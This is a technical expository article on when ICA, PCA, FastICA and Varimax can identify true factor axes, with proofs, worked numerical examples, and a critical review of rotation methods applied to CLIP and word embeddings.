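Cramér's theorem is consistent with the central limit theorem. Sums of independent non-Gaussian variables approach a Gaussian as more variables are added, but no finite sum is exactly Gaussian. Darmois and Skitovich's result concerns exact independence. How well a finite sample can reveal the remaining difference from a Gaussian is a separate question.

Engineers were separating mixed signals before they knew why it worked. According to Pavan and Miranda, Ans, Hérault and Jutten showed in 1985 that it was possible, and early methods simply tried to make the outputs independent, without a rigorous reason to expect that independent outputs would be the original signals. Comon supplied one by applying Darmois and Skitovich's theorem. Leemann and colleagues restate his result for concept discovery. Let e = Dz, where D has full rank and the factors are independent with nonzero variances,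 at most one of them Gaussian. If a matrix M makes the coordinates of Me independent, then

Me = PSz,

with P and S as before. Any method that achieves independent outputs has thus found the factors, up to their order, sign and scale.

The proof needs three steps, the first of which reduces the problem to a rotation. The outputs are y = Cz with C = MD. Rescale the outputs and the factors so that they all have variance one, which affects only S. Both sets of variables are uncorrelated, so their covariance matrices are both the identity I, and

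I = Cov(y) = C Cov(z) Cᵀ = CCᵀ.

Hence C is a rotation.

Next, suppose that C is not a signed permutation. Then at least two of its columns have two or more nonzero entries. (If only one column did, the other K − 1 columns would lie along K − 1 different coordinate axes, and that column, perpendicular to them all, would have to lie along the remaining axis, with only one nonzero entry.) The factor corresponding to each such column contributes to at least two outputs. Those outputs are independent of each other, so by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem the factor must be Gaussian.

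That makes at least two Gaussian factors, and we assumed at most one. So C must be a signed permutation.

The second step compares only two outputs at a time, so it is enough to check that every pair of outputs is independent, which is much easier than checking all 512 coordinates of an embedding jointly. The *independence* assumption, however, is that all the factors are jointly independent. Pavan and Miranda point out that pairwise independence of the factors does not guarantee recovery in general. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) weakens the assumption to require only that no factor's value changes the mean of another, but under a more complicated condition on the distributions. The linearity of e = Dz matters just as much, because if the mixing can be an arbitrary nonlinear function, independent outputs are easy to construct and need not be the factors.

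### What PCA needs instead

Principal component analysis (PCA), the more familiar way to choose axes, takes the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most and least. These are the same directions that the singular value decomposition gave earlier. Comon describes ICA as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only "up to the second order", that is, through variances and covariances. Leemann and colleagues prove that PCA can also identify the factors, but under quite different conditions.

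| | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | uncorrelated, with nonzero and unequal variances | independent, with nonzero variances, at most one Gaussian |
| Matrix D | orthonormal | any matrix of full rank |
| Condition on M | orthonormal, with uncorrelated outputs | independent outputs |
| What remains open | order and sign | order, sign and scale |

To see why the variances must differ, suppose D is a rotation, darkness has a variance of 4 and roundness has a variance of 1. The cloud is an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. If the analyst's axes are off by an angle θ, the covariance of the outputs has size 3 sin θ cos θ, which is zero only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. The 3 is the difference between the two variances, so if they were equal, the outputs would be uncorrelated at every angle and PCA could not determine the axes.

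In the running example, PCA fails on both counts, because darkness and roundness have equal variances and their directions are 37 degrees apart. Making the variances unequal would not be enough, because PCA always returns perpendicular axes and the columns of D are not perpendicular. Leemann and colleagues say that requiring a network to encode the true factors orthogonally is arguably a strong condition. ICA doesn't require this, because whitening makes the factors' directions perpendicular whatever D was.

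The proofs of the two theorems use the same fact about matrices. In Leemann and colleagues' proof for PCA, a rotation C turns the diagonal matrix of the factors' variances into another diagonal matrix. If the variances all differ, only signed permutations can do this, but if two are equal, other rotations can too. Hyvärinen and colleagues' proof for ICA replaces the variances with the second derivatives ℓ₁″(z₁), …, ℓ_K″(z_K). These change from point to point unless a factor is Gaussian, so for non-Gaussian factors there is always some point z at which they all differ, even if the factors' variances are equal.

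ICA requires full independence. The earlier example of four points with uncorrelated but dependent coordinates fails this requirement, though it would meet PCA's if we stretched one axis to make the variances unequal. PCA can also identify Gaussian factors, which ICA cannot. Leemann and colleagues doubt that ICA's conditions often hold in practice, because concepts tend to occur together, as darkness and jack-o'-lanterns do, and many popular generative models use a Gaussian embedding space.

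### One Gaussian factor, several, and a round cloud that is not Gaussian

The theorem allows one Gaussian factor because the axes of the other factors determine its axis. Suppose that darkness is Laplace and roundness is Gaussian. The cross-cumulant becomes 3 sin²θ cos²θ, which is still zero only at multiples of 90 degrees. The cloud has one streak, along the darkness axis, and after whitening the roundness axis must be perpendicular to it.

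With two or more Gaussian factors, elimination leaves a plane or a larger space instead of a line, and the data don't determine the axes within it. Boscolo, Pan and Roychowdhury (2002), in *Beyond Comon's Identifiability Theorem for Independent Component Analysis*, proved that we can still separate the non-Gaussian factors, however many Gaussian factors there are. This follows from the proof of Comon's theorem, which shows that a non-Gaussian factor can contribute to only one output. Its column in the rotation C therefore has a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1. Each row of C also has length one, so the other entries in that row are zero and no other factor can contribute to that output. The Gaussian factors can therefore mix only with each other.

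If an embedding with 512 coordinates contains 12 non-Gaussian factors and 500 Gaussian ones, the data leave 124,750 of the rotation's 130,816 angles free but still fix 12 axes completely. An analyst can therefore interpret those 12 axes, but not the other 500. Any axis along which the embeddings look Gaussian should be treated with suspicion, unless it is the only such axis.

Conversely, a cloud can be round but not Gaussian. Suppose we toss a coin for each image. If it comes up heads, we set both coordinates to zero; if tails, we draw them independently from a zero-mean Gaussian with variance 2. Each coordinate then has variance 1 and an excess kurtosis of 3, as high as that of a Laplace variable. Yet every rotation leaves the distribution unchanged, so no axes stand out. Comon's theorem doesn't apply because the coin toss makes the two coordinates dependent. If one is nonzero, so is the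 other. The cross-cumulant is 1 at every angle, so no rotation makes the coordinates independent.

Something similar could happen in a real network if the length of the embedding varied from image to image, say with contrast, while its direction was uniformly random. Every coordinate would have heavy tails, and an analyst might mistake the coordinates for sparse concepts. High kurtosis along an axis is therefore weak evidence that the axis is special. We also need to know that the kurtosis falls when we rotate the axis.

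### FastICA

The theorems guarantee that only the right rotation has independent outputs, but they don't provide a way to find it. Trying every rotation is infeasible in 512 dimensions, so the usual approach is to look for one non-Gaussian direction at a time. FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja introduced in 1997, works this way. Hyvärinen's *Publications by topic* describes it as probably the most widely used ICA algorithm.

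FastICA first whitens the embeddings. It then picks a random direction r of length one and improves it repeatedly. In the version based on kurtosis, each step replaces r by

E[w (r·w)³] − 3r,

where w is the whitened embedding, and rescales the result to length one. To see what this does, write r₁, …, r_K for the components of r along the true factors. The step turns each r_i into κ_i r_i³. Cubing shrinks small components far more than large ones, so whichever factor has a head start soon dominates. With two Laplace factors and a start 40 degrees away from the darkness axis, the angle falls to 31 degrees after one step, then to 12, then to half a degree.

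Once the direction stops changing, FastICA looks for the next one among the directions perpendicular to it, and so on until it has K axes. The random start matters because at exactly 45 degrees, where whitening leaves the axes in the running example, the two components are equal and remain equal after cubing, so the search would stay there.

FastICA searches for peaks of non-Gaussianity, and each factor has two, one for each sign. The central limit theorem suggests that a blend of independent factors is usually closer to Gaussian than the factors themselves. Hyvärinen and Oja state this for factors with identical distributions, but when the distributions differ, a blend can be less Gaussian than one of its factors. If two factors have excess kurtoses κ₁ = 3 and κ₂ = 1, a direction 60 degrees away from the second factor has an excess kurtosis of 1.75. The second factor is still a local peak,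 because small turns away from it lower the kurtosis.

Hyvärinen and Oja also warn that a few extreme observations, which may be errors, can determine the measured kurtosis. They recommend replacing the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly, such as the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, which leaves the rest of the algorithm much the same.

FastICA returns K axes whether or not the conditions of Comon's theorem hold. For the coin-toss cloud, the average E[w (r·w)³] equals 6r for every direction r. Each update subtracts 3r from this average, leaving 3r, and then rescales the result to r. The algorithm therefore stops at its starting direction, and a second run from another random direction returns different axes with the same excess kurtosis of 3.

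## The Varimax theorem, premise by premise

FastICA finds its axes one after another, while Varimax, an older method, scores a whole set of axes at once and looks for the rotation with the highest score. Thurstone rotated his axes by hand and judged the result by eye. In 1958 another psychologist, Henry Kaiser, replaced that judgement with the Varimax formula, which a computer could maximise. Rohe and Zeng call Varimax the most popular way of computing a factor rotation.

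### What Varimax maximises

For each axis, Varimax squares the coordinates of all the images and computes the variance of the squares. The score is the sum of these variances. If y_il is the coordinate of image i on axis l, and there are n images, the score is

V = Σ_l [ (1/n) Σ_i y_il⁴ − ((1/n) Σ_i y_il²)² ].

Suppose four images have the coordinates 2, 0, 0 and 0 on some axis. The squares are 4, 0, 0 and 0, with a variance of 3. Four images at 1, −1, 1 and −1 have the same average square, but their squares are all equal, so the variance is 0. Varimax favors high variance, and therefore axes on which a few images have large coordinates and the rest lie near zero.

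Rohe and Zeng explain the geometry with a single point at distance 1 from the centre of a plane. Its coordinates satisfy x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = 1 − 2x₁²x₂², which is largest when an axis passes through the point. With many points, the axes generally can't pass through all of them, so their position is a compromise. Because the score uses fourth powers, a point three times as far from the centre counts 81 times as much, so the position of the axes depends mostly on the images at the far ends of the streaks.

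After whitening, the average square of every coordinate is 1 under any rotation, so the subtracted part of the score is constant and Varimax maximises the sum of the kurtoses. Bing, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* that Varimax in this case coincides with another classical criterion, quartimax, and closely resembles the version of FastICA that uses kurtosis and updates all the axes together.

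The theorems below concern varimax without rescaling, but the varimax function in the statistics software R rescales every row of the table to length one by default. Kaiser first recommended this rescaling and later advised against it.

### Rohe and Zeng's theorem

Rohe and Zeng study a table A with n rows and d columns whose expected value is

E(A) = ZBYᵀ.

Each row of Z holds the K factors of one row of the table, each row of Y describes one column of the table, and the K × K matrix B connects the two. The theorem assumes that the rows of Z are independent draws from one distribution, the K factors within a row are independent, and each factor has variance one and is leptokurtic. The procedure computes the leading K singular vectors of the centred table, keeps them at unit length and rotates them with Varimax.

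If there were no noise, these singular vectors would be the whitened factors turned by an unknown rotation. Whitening removes the factors' means, variances and correlations but preserves the rest of their distribution, including the kurtosis. Rohe and Zeng prove that Varimax undoes the unknown rotation. As the numbers of rows and columns grow together, every row of the estimate converges to the true row of Z, up to the order and signs of the factors, even if the table is noisy and mostly zeros. They therefore describe Varimax as performing statistical inference, since the rotation estimates something real in the model.

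The main example is a table of citations among 22,688 academic journals. With ten axes, Varimax produced axes for recognisable disciplines such as medicine, earth science and mathematics. The *Annals of Probability* scored highest on the mathematics axis, while three leading statistics journals scored highest on the axes for computing and economics. With 50 axes, all four journals shared an axis for probability and statistics, and with 100 axes that one split in two. Nobody knows the true factors behind citations, so the example can't confirm the theorem. It does show that the axes depend on the number of axes, K, which the analyst chooses, and the theorem makes them unique only once K is fixed.

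### The version for embeddings

Zhao and colleagues adapt the theorem to a table A in which each row is the embedding of one image. Their model is

A = ZYᵀ, with YᵀY = I.

The matrix Y takes the place of D in e = Dz. Each of its K columns is the direction along which one factor moves the embedding, and YᵀY = I makes these directions perpendicular and of unit length. Zhao and colleagues assume that the rows of Z are independent and identically distributed, that the entries within a row are independent, and that each entry has a kurtosis above 3. Under these premises, the expected Varimax score is highest only on the true axes, up to order and sign.

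Zhao and colleagues drop Rohe and Zeng's assumption of equal variances, so some concepts can vary more strongly than others. That assumption was harmless in Rohe and Zeng's model because B can absorb any difference in scale. Zhao and colleagues leave B out to make the result easier to read, so each embedding becomes a sum of concept directions, each weighted by how strongly the image expresses the concept. Without B, differences in scale must stay in Z, because moving them into Y would give the columns of Y different lengths. The new model allows unequal variances but requires orthonormal directions, which the older model did not require.

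The theorem also needs centred factors. Zhao and colleagues define Z − E(Z) in the statement of their theorem but apply the score to Z itself, while their proof uses the centred version. For two independent yes/no concepts, each present in 90% of the images and coded as 1 or 0, the score without centring is 0.18 on the true axes and 0.40 on axes turned by 45 degrees. The turned axes score higher because 81% of the images sit at the point (1, 1), and one turned axis passes through that point, so those images have a nonzero coordinate only on that axis. With centring, the true axes score higher, at 0.12 compared with 0.07.

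Subtracting the average embedding from every row is enough to centre every factor, because the model is linear. Zhao and colleagues list a decomposition algorithm that rescales the table but doesn't subtract the average. In their separate test of whether any structure exists, they discard the first singular vector because it mostly captures the mean.

### The proof

Let the factors z_j have mean zero, variance s_j² and excess kurtosis κ_j, and let r_jl be the component of axis l along factor j. The coordinate on axis l is then y_l = Σ_j r_jl z_j. Since the r_jl form a rotation matrix, Σ_l r_jl² = 1 for each factor j and Σ_j r_jl² = 1 for each axis l.

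When we multiply out y_l⁴, we get products of four factors. Any product that contains some factor an odd number of times averages to zero, because the factors are independent and centred. What remains is

E[y_l⁴] = Σ_j κ_j s_j⁴ r_jl⁴ + 3(Σ_j s_j² r_jl²)².

Subtracting the square of E[y_l²] = Σ_j s_j² r_jl² and adding up the axes gives the expected score:

Σ_l [ Σ_j κ_j s_j⁴ r_jl⁴ + 2(Σ_j s_j² r_jl²)² ].

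With n images the expectation is 1 − 1/n times this, which doesn't change where the peak is.

If every κ_j is positive, the part with the kurtoses is largest when the rotation is a signed permutation. Each r_jl² lies between 0 and 1, so r_jl⁴ is at most r_jl². For any factor j, the r_jl² sum to 1 over the axes, so the r_jl⁴ sum to at most 1, and they reach 1 only if a single entry is 1 or −1 and the others are zero. A rotation that meets this condition for every factor is a signed permutation.

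In the part with the variances, Σ_j s_j² r_jl² is a weighted average of the factors' variances. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so

(Σ_j s_j² r_jl²)² ≤ Σ_j s_j⁴ r_jl².

Summing over the axes shows that the variance part is at most 2Σ_j s_j⁴, and signed permutations reach this bound. Signed permutations therefore maximise both parts. Other rotations may also maximise the variance part, but none of them maximises the kurtosis part, so only signed permutations maximise the sum.

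The proof published by Zhao and colleagues ends with a bound that is K times too large. For two Laplace factors with variance one, the bound is 20, but the score never exceeds 10. Signed permutations therefore do not reach the bound, contrary to the published proof. The argument above still establishes the theorem as stated by Zhao and colleagues for centred factors.

### Laplace factors and uniform factors

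For two factors with variance one and axes turned by an angle θ, the expected score simplifies to

4 + (κ₁ + κ₂)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The bracket with the cosine and sine is 1 on the true axes and ½ at 45 degrees.

| Two factors | Excess kurtosis of each | Score on the true axes | Score at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

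If darkness and roundness are both uniform, Varimax chooses the worst possible axes. The cloud is a square, its corners are the points farthest from the centre, and Varimax runs the axes through the corners. Comon's theorem shows that the right axes are identifiable, so Varimax fails because its criterion favours only high kurtosis. A review, *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), contrasts ICA, which needs non-Gaussian factors, with the Varimax theorem, which needs factors with a particular kind of heavy tail.

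Other rotation methods recover the true axes of the square. FastICA turns each component r_i into κ_i r_i³, so a negative kurtosis changes only the sign. Maximizing the sum of the squared kurtoses also works, since for two uniform factors the sum is 2.88 on the true axes and 0.72 at 45 degrees.

The premise that every factor must be leptokurtic is slightly stronger than necessary. In the formula for two factors, only the sum κ₁ + κ₂ matters. One Laplace and one uniform factor score 5.8 on the true axes and 4.9 at 45 degrees, so Varimax finds both axes. For any number of factors with variance one, Varimax identifies the axes exactly when κ_i + κ_j is positive for every pair. If some pair has a sum of zero or less, rotating those two axes by 45 degrees doesn't lower the score.

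For the converse, let m_j = 1 − Σ_l r_jl⁴ measure how far a rotation spreads factor j over several axes. The rotation lowers the score by Σ_j κ_j m_j relative to the true axes. The condition on pairs allows at most one factor to have κ_j ≤ 0. If that is the first factor, every other κ_j must exceed −κ₁. Since r_1l² + r_jl² ≤ 1 on every axis, m₁ is at most the sum of the other m_j. Any gain in the score from spreading the first factor is therefore smaller than the loss from spreading the others.

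Varimax can therefore still recover the axes with one Gaussian factor, as in Comon's theorem, or with one mildly flat factor among strongly leptokurtic ones, but not with two flat factors.

### Balanced concepts

Many concepts are simply present or absent. If a yes/no concept is present in a share p of the images, its excess kurtosis is

(1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p)).

This is positive only if p(1 − p) is less than 1/6, which means that p is below about 21% or above about 79%.

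| Share of images with the concept | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95.0 |
| 5% | 15.1 |
| 10% | 5.1 |
| 21% | about 0 |
| 30% | −1.2 |
| 50% | −2.0 |

Suppose that half of the photographs in a collection show indoor scenes, half were taken by day, and the two properties are independent. If each property is coded as +1 or −1, the photographs fall on the four corners of a square. Every squared coordinate is then 1, so the Varimax score on the true axes is 0, the lowest possible. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises the score to 2, and Varimax returns these rotated axes. One runs from "outdoors at night" to "indoors by day", with all other photographs at zero. The other runs from "indoors at night" to "outdoors by day". An analyst who looked at the highest-scoring photographs on each axis would find them coherent, and might not suspect that the data contained two simpler concepts.

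The failure is detectable in the result, because the excess kurtosis along both returned axes is −1, which violates the premise.

The condition on pairs allows one balanced concept if every other factor has an excess kurtosis above 2. A yes/no concept exceeds that value if it is present in less than about 15% or more than about 85% of the images. Varimax would mix a balanced concept with one present in 18% of the images, even though the second is leptokurtic.

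How plausible the premise is for embeddings therefore depends on the images as much as on the network. In a collection with 1,000 equally common classes, membership of any one class has an excess kurtosis of almost 1,000. But broad properties, such as indoor against outdoor or male against female, may well split a collection roughly in half. Researchers often balance a test set so that a classifier can't succeed by guessing the more common answer. Balancing two independent properties this way also makes Varimax mix them. Varimax would find different axes in a collection where both properties were rare, even if the network and its embedding of each image stayed the same.

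Rohe and Zeng encounter the same condition in a model of social networks where each person may belong to several overlapping groups. They call it rather strange, and note that another rotation from the ICA literature would remove it. Pensky (2023), in *Seconder of the vote of thanks to Rohe & Zeng*, found in simulations that even a positive excess kurtosis can harm recovery as much as noise does if it is close to zero. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sufficient sample size that grows without limit as the excess kurtosis falls to zero.

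### From sparsity to kurtosis

Thurstone wanted axes with as many zeros as possible, and this kind of sparsity is closely related to kurtosis. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable with a finite fourth moment is leptokurtic if it equals zero with probability above 5/6 but below 1, whatever the distribution of its nonzero values.

The reason is easiest to see when the variable has mean zero. Let p be the probability that it is not zero, and let μ₂ and μ₄ be the average square and the average fourth power of its nonzero values. The variance is pμ₂ and the fourth moment is pμ₄. Since μ₄ is at least μ₂², the kurtosis is at least

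pμ₂² / (pμ₂)² = 1/p.

The kurtosis exceeds 3 when p is below 1/3. The earlier example, a variable that is 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 otherwise, has p = 1/3, so its excess kurtosis is zero.

If the nonzero values are mostly positive, as for a concept that is either absent or present, the mean is no longer zero and the requirement is stricter. A yes/no concept must be absent from more than 79% of the images. Rohe and Zeng prove that a threshold of 5/6, or about 83%, is sufficient for every distribution. The most common value doesn't have to be zero, because adding a constant to a variable doesn't change its kurtosis. A concept that is present at full strength in 90% of the images therefore qualifies too.

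Coordinates of real embeddings are hardly ever exactly zero, so Rohe and Zeng also consider a sparse variable X with variance one plus a small independent disturbance W. If the variance of W is below ε and the kurtosis of X is at least 3(1 + ε)², the sum is still leptokurtic, whatever the kurtosis of W. If W has a tenth of the variance of X, for example, an excess kurtosis of 0.63 in X is enough.

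Sparsity is sufficient for leptokurtosis but not necessary, since a Laplace variable is leptokurtic and almost never exactly zero. The result provides a way to judge the premise visually. Thurstone plotted every pair of factors and checked for two streaks, many points near the centre and few elsewhere. He wrote that a round plot "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". He had no probability model, so he had no notion of true axes that his method might miss. Rohe and Zeng argue that his plots can nonetheless be used to assess the condition that Varimax needs.

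### Independent images, independent factors

The proof uses the assumption that the images are independent draws from one distribution mainly to replace averages over the images with expectations. Neighbouring frames of a video or words of a text are not independent, but in a large sample this dependence mostly reduces the amount of information and hardly moves the peak of the score.

Identical distributions matter more. Suppose someone pools high-contrast and low-contrast photographs, and every factor varies more in the high-contrast group. Even if the factors are independent within each group, they are dependent in the pool, because a photograph with a large value of one factor is more likely to be high-contrast, and therefore more likely to have large values of the others.

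Independence between the factors removed the unwanted products from E[y_l⁴]. The proof involves products of at most four factors, so it needs less than full independence. It requires only that every such product containing some factor an odd number of times average to zero, and that E[z_i² z_j²] equal s_i² s_j² for every pair of factors. Rohe and Zeng say that independence is sufficient for their results but not necessary.

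The coin-toss cloud violates the condition on pairs, and its Varimax score is 10 at every angle, the same score that two Laplace factors have on their true axes. Independence between the factors is probably the least plausible premise for embeddings, because concepts often occur together.

### Perpendicular directions and whitening

The easiest premise to overlook is YᵀY = I, because it is part of the model and not on the list of assumptions. It lets Zhao and colleagues skip whitening. They write the table as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are unit-length singular vectors and Σ contains the singular values, and they apply Varimax to UΣ. If Y is orthonormal, UΣ differs from Z only by a rotation, so a rotation can recover the factors.

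In the running example, the directions of darkness and roundness are not perpendicular, and neither are their read-out vectors, so no rotation of the embeddings can recover both factors. If the factors are Laplace-distributed, the Varimax score is 202 on the raw coordinates and reaches its maximum of 287 on (1, 1) and (1, −1), the same equal blends that PCA returns.

Whitening before rotating solves the problem because it makes the true axes perpendicular. Varimax then finds them because they score 10 and all others score less. Rohe and Zeng also whiten, by rotating U instead of UΣ. They warn that Varimax generally can't recover the factors from UΣ if the columns of Y are correlated, and that factor analysts still commonly scale the singular vectors before rotating. Bing and colleagues also rotate whitened components, and allow the factors' directions to be at any angle to one another.

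Whitening also changes what the other premises have to do. For two factors in the unwhitened model, the true axes beat axes turned by θ by

2 sin²θ cos²θ [κ₁s₁⁴ + κ₂s₂⁴ + 2(s₁² − s₂²)²].

The last term in the bracket depends on the variances. It is positive whenever they differ, and it can compensate for zero or even negative excess kurtosis. For two Gaussian factors with variances of 4 and 1, the Varimax criterion is 34 on the true axes and 25 at 45 degrees, so Varimax identifies the factors although neither is leptokurtic. It also identifies two uniform factors, which have negative excess kurtosis, when their variances are 9 and 1.

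| | Varimax on UΣ | Varimax on U |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of the factors | perpendicular and of equal length | any, if linearly independent |
| Effect of unequal variances | help to fix the axes | none, since whitening removes them |
| Condition for two factors | κ₁s₁⁴ + κ₂s₂⁴ + 2(s₁² − s₂²)² > 0 | κ₁ + κ₂ > 0 |

In the model of Zhao and colleagues, PCA alone therefore identifies the axes if the directions are orthonormal, the factors are centred and uncorrelated, and their variances all differ. The rotation would then be unnecessary, and the premise about kurtosis would matter only when some variances are equal. Yet Zhao and colleagues report that in CLIP the rotated axes are easier to interpret than the singular vectors. Either many of the variances are too close to distinguish in the sample, or some premise of the model is false for these embeddings. For example, the directions may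 not be perpendicular, or the missing centring step may distort the singular vectors.

A loss that depends only on inner products does not fix the angles between concept directions, so there is no general reason to expect them to be perpendicular. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so unrelated concepts may be nearly perpendicular by chance. But related concepts, such as dogs and wolves, could easily share part of their directions.

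Whitening stretches the directions in which the embeddings vary least, which amplifies noise if those directions contain mostly noise. It also discards the variances, leaving only the kurtosis to fix the axes. An analyst can still describe each embedding as a sum of concept directions, because undoing the whitening and the rotation gives an estimate of D, whose columns are the directions of the factors at their actual angles to one another.

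### Finding the maximum

The theorem describes the global maximum of the score but gives no method for finding it. With K axes, K!·2^K rotations reach that maximum, which is harmless because they differ only in the order and signs of the axes. But according to Bing and colleagues, the score also has local maxima and other points where a search can stop, and no existing algorithm for the full Varimax problem comes with a guarantee. Rohe and Zeng's theorem likewise covers only the global maximum.

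Bing and colleagues propose finding one axis at a time, much as FastICA does. They search for the direction with the largest sum of fourth powers, repeat the search from different starting points, and then adjust the K directions to make them exactly perpendicular. They prove that if the factors are independent, centred and leptokurtic, a search that starts close enough to a true axis ends near it, with an error that depends on the noise and the sample size.

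An analyst who uses ordinary Varimax can at least run it from several random rotations and compare the results. If the runs end at different axes with different scores, some of them stopped at a local maximum. If they end at different axes with the same score, as they would for the coin-toss cloud, the data may not determine the axes.

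## What rotation finds in trained models

FastICA and Varimax return a full set of axes for any cloud of points, even a perfectly round one, which has no preferred directions. So before interpreting the axes they find in a trained network, it helps to know whether its embeddings have preferred directions at all. Zhao and colleagues devised a test for this and ran it on CLIP.

### A test for preferred directions

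The test uses whitened coordinates, because a stretched Gaussian cloud changes under rotation even if it has no structure beyond its variances. It applies a different random rotation to each image's coordinates, which preserves the image's distance from the centre but randomizes its direction, destroying any streaks in the cloud. If the original cloud had no preferred directions, the scrambled cloud has the same distribution, and any statistic should be about the same for both.

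Zhao and colleagues use two statistics, the mean absolute excess kurtosis of the coordinates and the highest Varimax score that any rotation of the cloud can reach. They scramble the cloud many times, and the p-value is the share of scrambled clouds that score at least as high as the original. For photographs from ImageNet's validation set, the original cloud differed clearly from the scrambled ones on both statistics.

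Zhao and colleagues also tested two kinds of noise. A table of random numbers not passed through any network gave p-values of 0.55 for kurtosis and 0.60 for Varimax. CLIP's embeddings of images with random pixels gave 0.62 and 0.81, so CLIP doesn't turn every input into obvious streaks. But they did not test an untrained network on real photographs, so we can't tell whether the streaks come from CLIP's training or would appear in almost any network that processed the same pictures.

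The test has an advantage over kurtosis alone. The coin-toss cloud had an excess kurtosis of 3 along every axis but no preferred directions. Scrambling preserves the distances from the centre, so the scrambled copies would have the same high kurtosis as the original, and the test would correctly find no preferred directions.

A low p-value shows that the cloud has a preferred direction, but it may have only one. Zhao and colleagues give the example of two equally large Gaussian clouds side by side, with their centres two standard deviations apart. The line through the centres is a preferred direction, but the cloud is perfectly round perpendicular to it, so all the other axes remain arbitrary. Varimax would not find even the preferred direction, because the excess kurtosis along it is −0.5, and after whitening the Varimax score is therefore highest when the axes share that direction as evenly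 as possible.

A low p-value also does not show that the data contain independent factors. Suppose every point lies on one of two perpendicular lines, half of them on each, at varying distances from the centre. Varimax would find the two lines, but the coordinates along them are dependent, since one is always zero when the other is not, and no other rotation makes them independent. Something like this may happen in ImageNet, where each photograph has a single class label, so being in one class rules out being in any other.

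The test also doesn't take into account what the images show. If a faulty camera took some of the photographs, and the fault shifted their embeddings in one direction, the cloud would have a streak caused by the camera. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the test guards only against noise that has no preferred directions.

### Removing backgrounds from CLIP

To find out what CLIP's preferred directions stand for, Zhao and colleagues rotate the leading singular vectors with Varimax and look at the images with the highest coordinates on each axis. They also label each axis automatically with the written descriptions, chosen from a pool, whose CLIP embeddings lie farthest along it. The top images on one axis showed butterflies feeding on flowers, and those on another showed screws and similar objects. Without rotation, the top images on one singular vector mixed furniture with animals, and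 those on another mixed screws with knitwear. This comparison covers only two axes per method, and Zhao and colleagues picked one of the two examples by hand to show rotation at its best.

They report, too, that their axes reproduce the original embeddings more faithfully than a comparable number of concepts from SpLiCE, a method that describes CLIP embeddings with a fixed vocabulary of words. Varimax deserves no credit for that. If R is the rotation, the rebuilt table is

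(UΣR)(VR)ᵀ = UΣRRᵀVᵀ = UΣVᵀ,

which is the same for every R, including no rotation at all.

Zhao and colleagues also used the axes to correct a classifier. In the Waterbirds data set, waterbirds tend to appear against water and landbirds against land. CLIP classifies a photograph by checking whether its embedding is closer to that of the text "a waterbird" or "a landbird", and it does badly when the background is misleading. They reduced the embeddings from 512 dimensions to 50 rotated axes, looked for axes whose best-matching descriptions shared a background but named different birds, set the coordinates on those axes to zero, and rebuilt the embeddings from the rest.

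They did the same with two other data sets. In iWildCam, which has camera-trap pictures of 182 animal species, they removed axes related to the camera's location. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blonde hair, they removed axes related to eyeglasses. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The worst group is the one on which the classifier is least accurate, such as a kind of bird against the wrong background.

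| Embeddings | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | iWildCam | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8 | 38.1 | 6.2 | 81.2 | 74.2 |
| Rebuilt from all 50 axes | 85.5 | 39.0 | 3.8 | 78.1 | 74.9 |
| Rebuilt without the unwanted axes | 89.6 | 60.7 | 18.8 | 82.6 | 75.1 |

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 22.6 points, and average accuracy also rose. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by less than one point, and its gap from average accuracy widened from 7.0 to 7.5 points.

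Accuracy on iWildCam tripled, but the average recall (the share of each species' pictures that the classifier gets right, averaged over the species) was still only 0.006. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would score 1/182, or about 0.0055. Removing the location axes may therefore have raised accuracy only by making the classifier name a common species more often.

Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the Waterbirds result depends on the rotation. They compare only the three kinds of embedding in the table. The middle row, which they call an SVD reconstruction, does not control for the rotation, because keeping all 50 axes gives the same embeddings whatever the rotation. A proper control would apply the same text rule to the unrotated singular vectors, or to randomly rotated ones, and delete the axes the rule picked out.

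Even with such a control, the experiment could show at best that Varimax separated backgrounds from birds as groups of axes, not that any single axis is correct. The axes are perpendicular, so deleting ten of them removes a ten-dimensional subspace, and the result depends only on that subspace. Rotating the ten deleted axes among themselves, and the forty remaining ones among themselves, would leave every prediction unchanged.

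Some of the axes don't look like elementary properties either. Zhao and colleagues found one axis for groups of dogs, one for single dogs and one for birds. When they subtracted the single-dog direction from the group direction and added the bird direction, the images farthest along the resulting direction showed groups of birds. They present this as a visual counterpart of the "king" and "queen" analogy. But if "dog" and "group" were the underlying factors, a method that recovered them would have returned an axis for each, and the arithmetic would have been unnecessary.

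A more recent method does not rely on independence. In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) rotate the embeddings of models like CLIP, keep only the k largest coordinates of each image, rotate back and measure the error. They then adjust the rotation to minimise that error. Like Varimax, this favours axes on which each image has a few large coordinates.

In user studies, participants preferred the resulting concepts to those of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the most popular tool for finding concepts in language models. An SAE learns many more directions than the embedding has coordinates and rebuilds each embedding from a few of those directions. Based on their results, Kubaty and colleagues suggest that changing the axes can make embeddings interpretable without the extra directions.

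### Word axes across languages

Older work on word embeddings compared different rotations of the same data. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied FastICA to 300-dimensional word embeddings and labelled each axis with its highest-scoring word. The vector for "ferrari" had large coordinates on the axes for cars and Italian things, and the vector for "kurosawa" had large coordinates on the axes for film and Japanese things.

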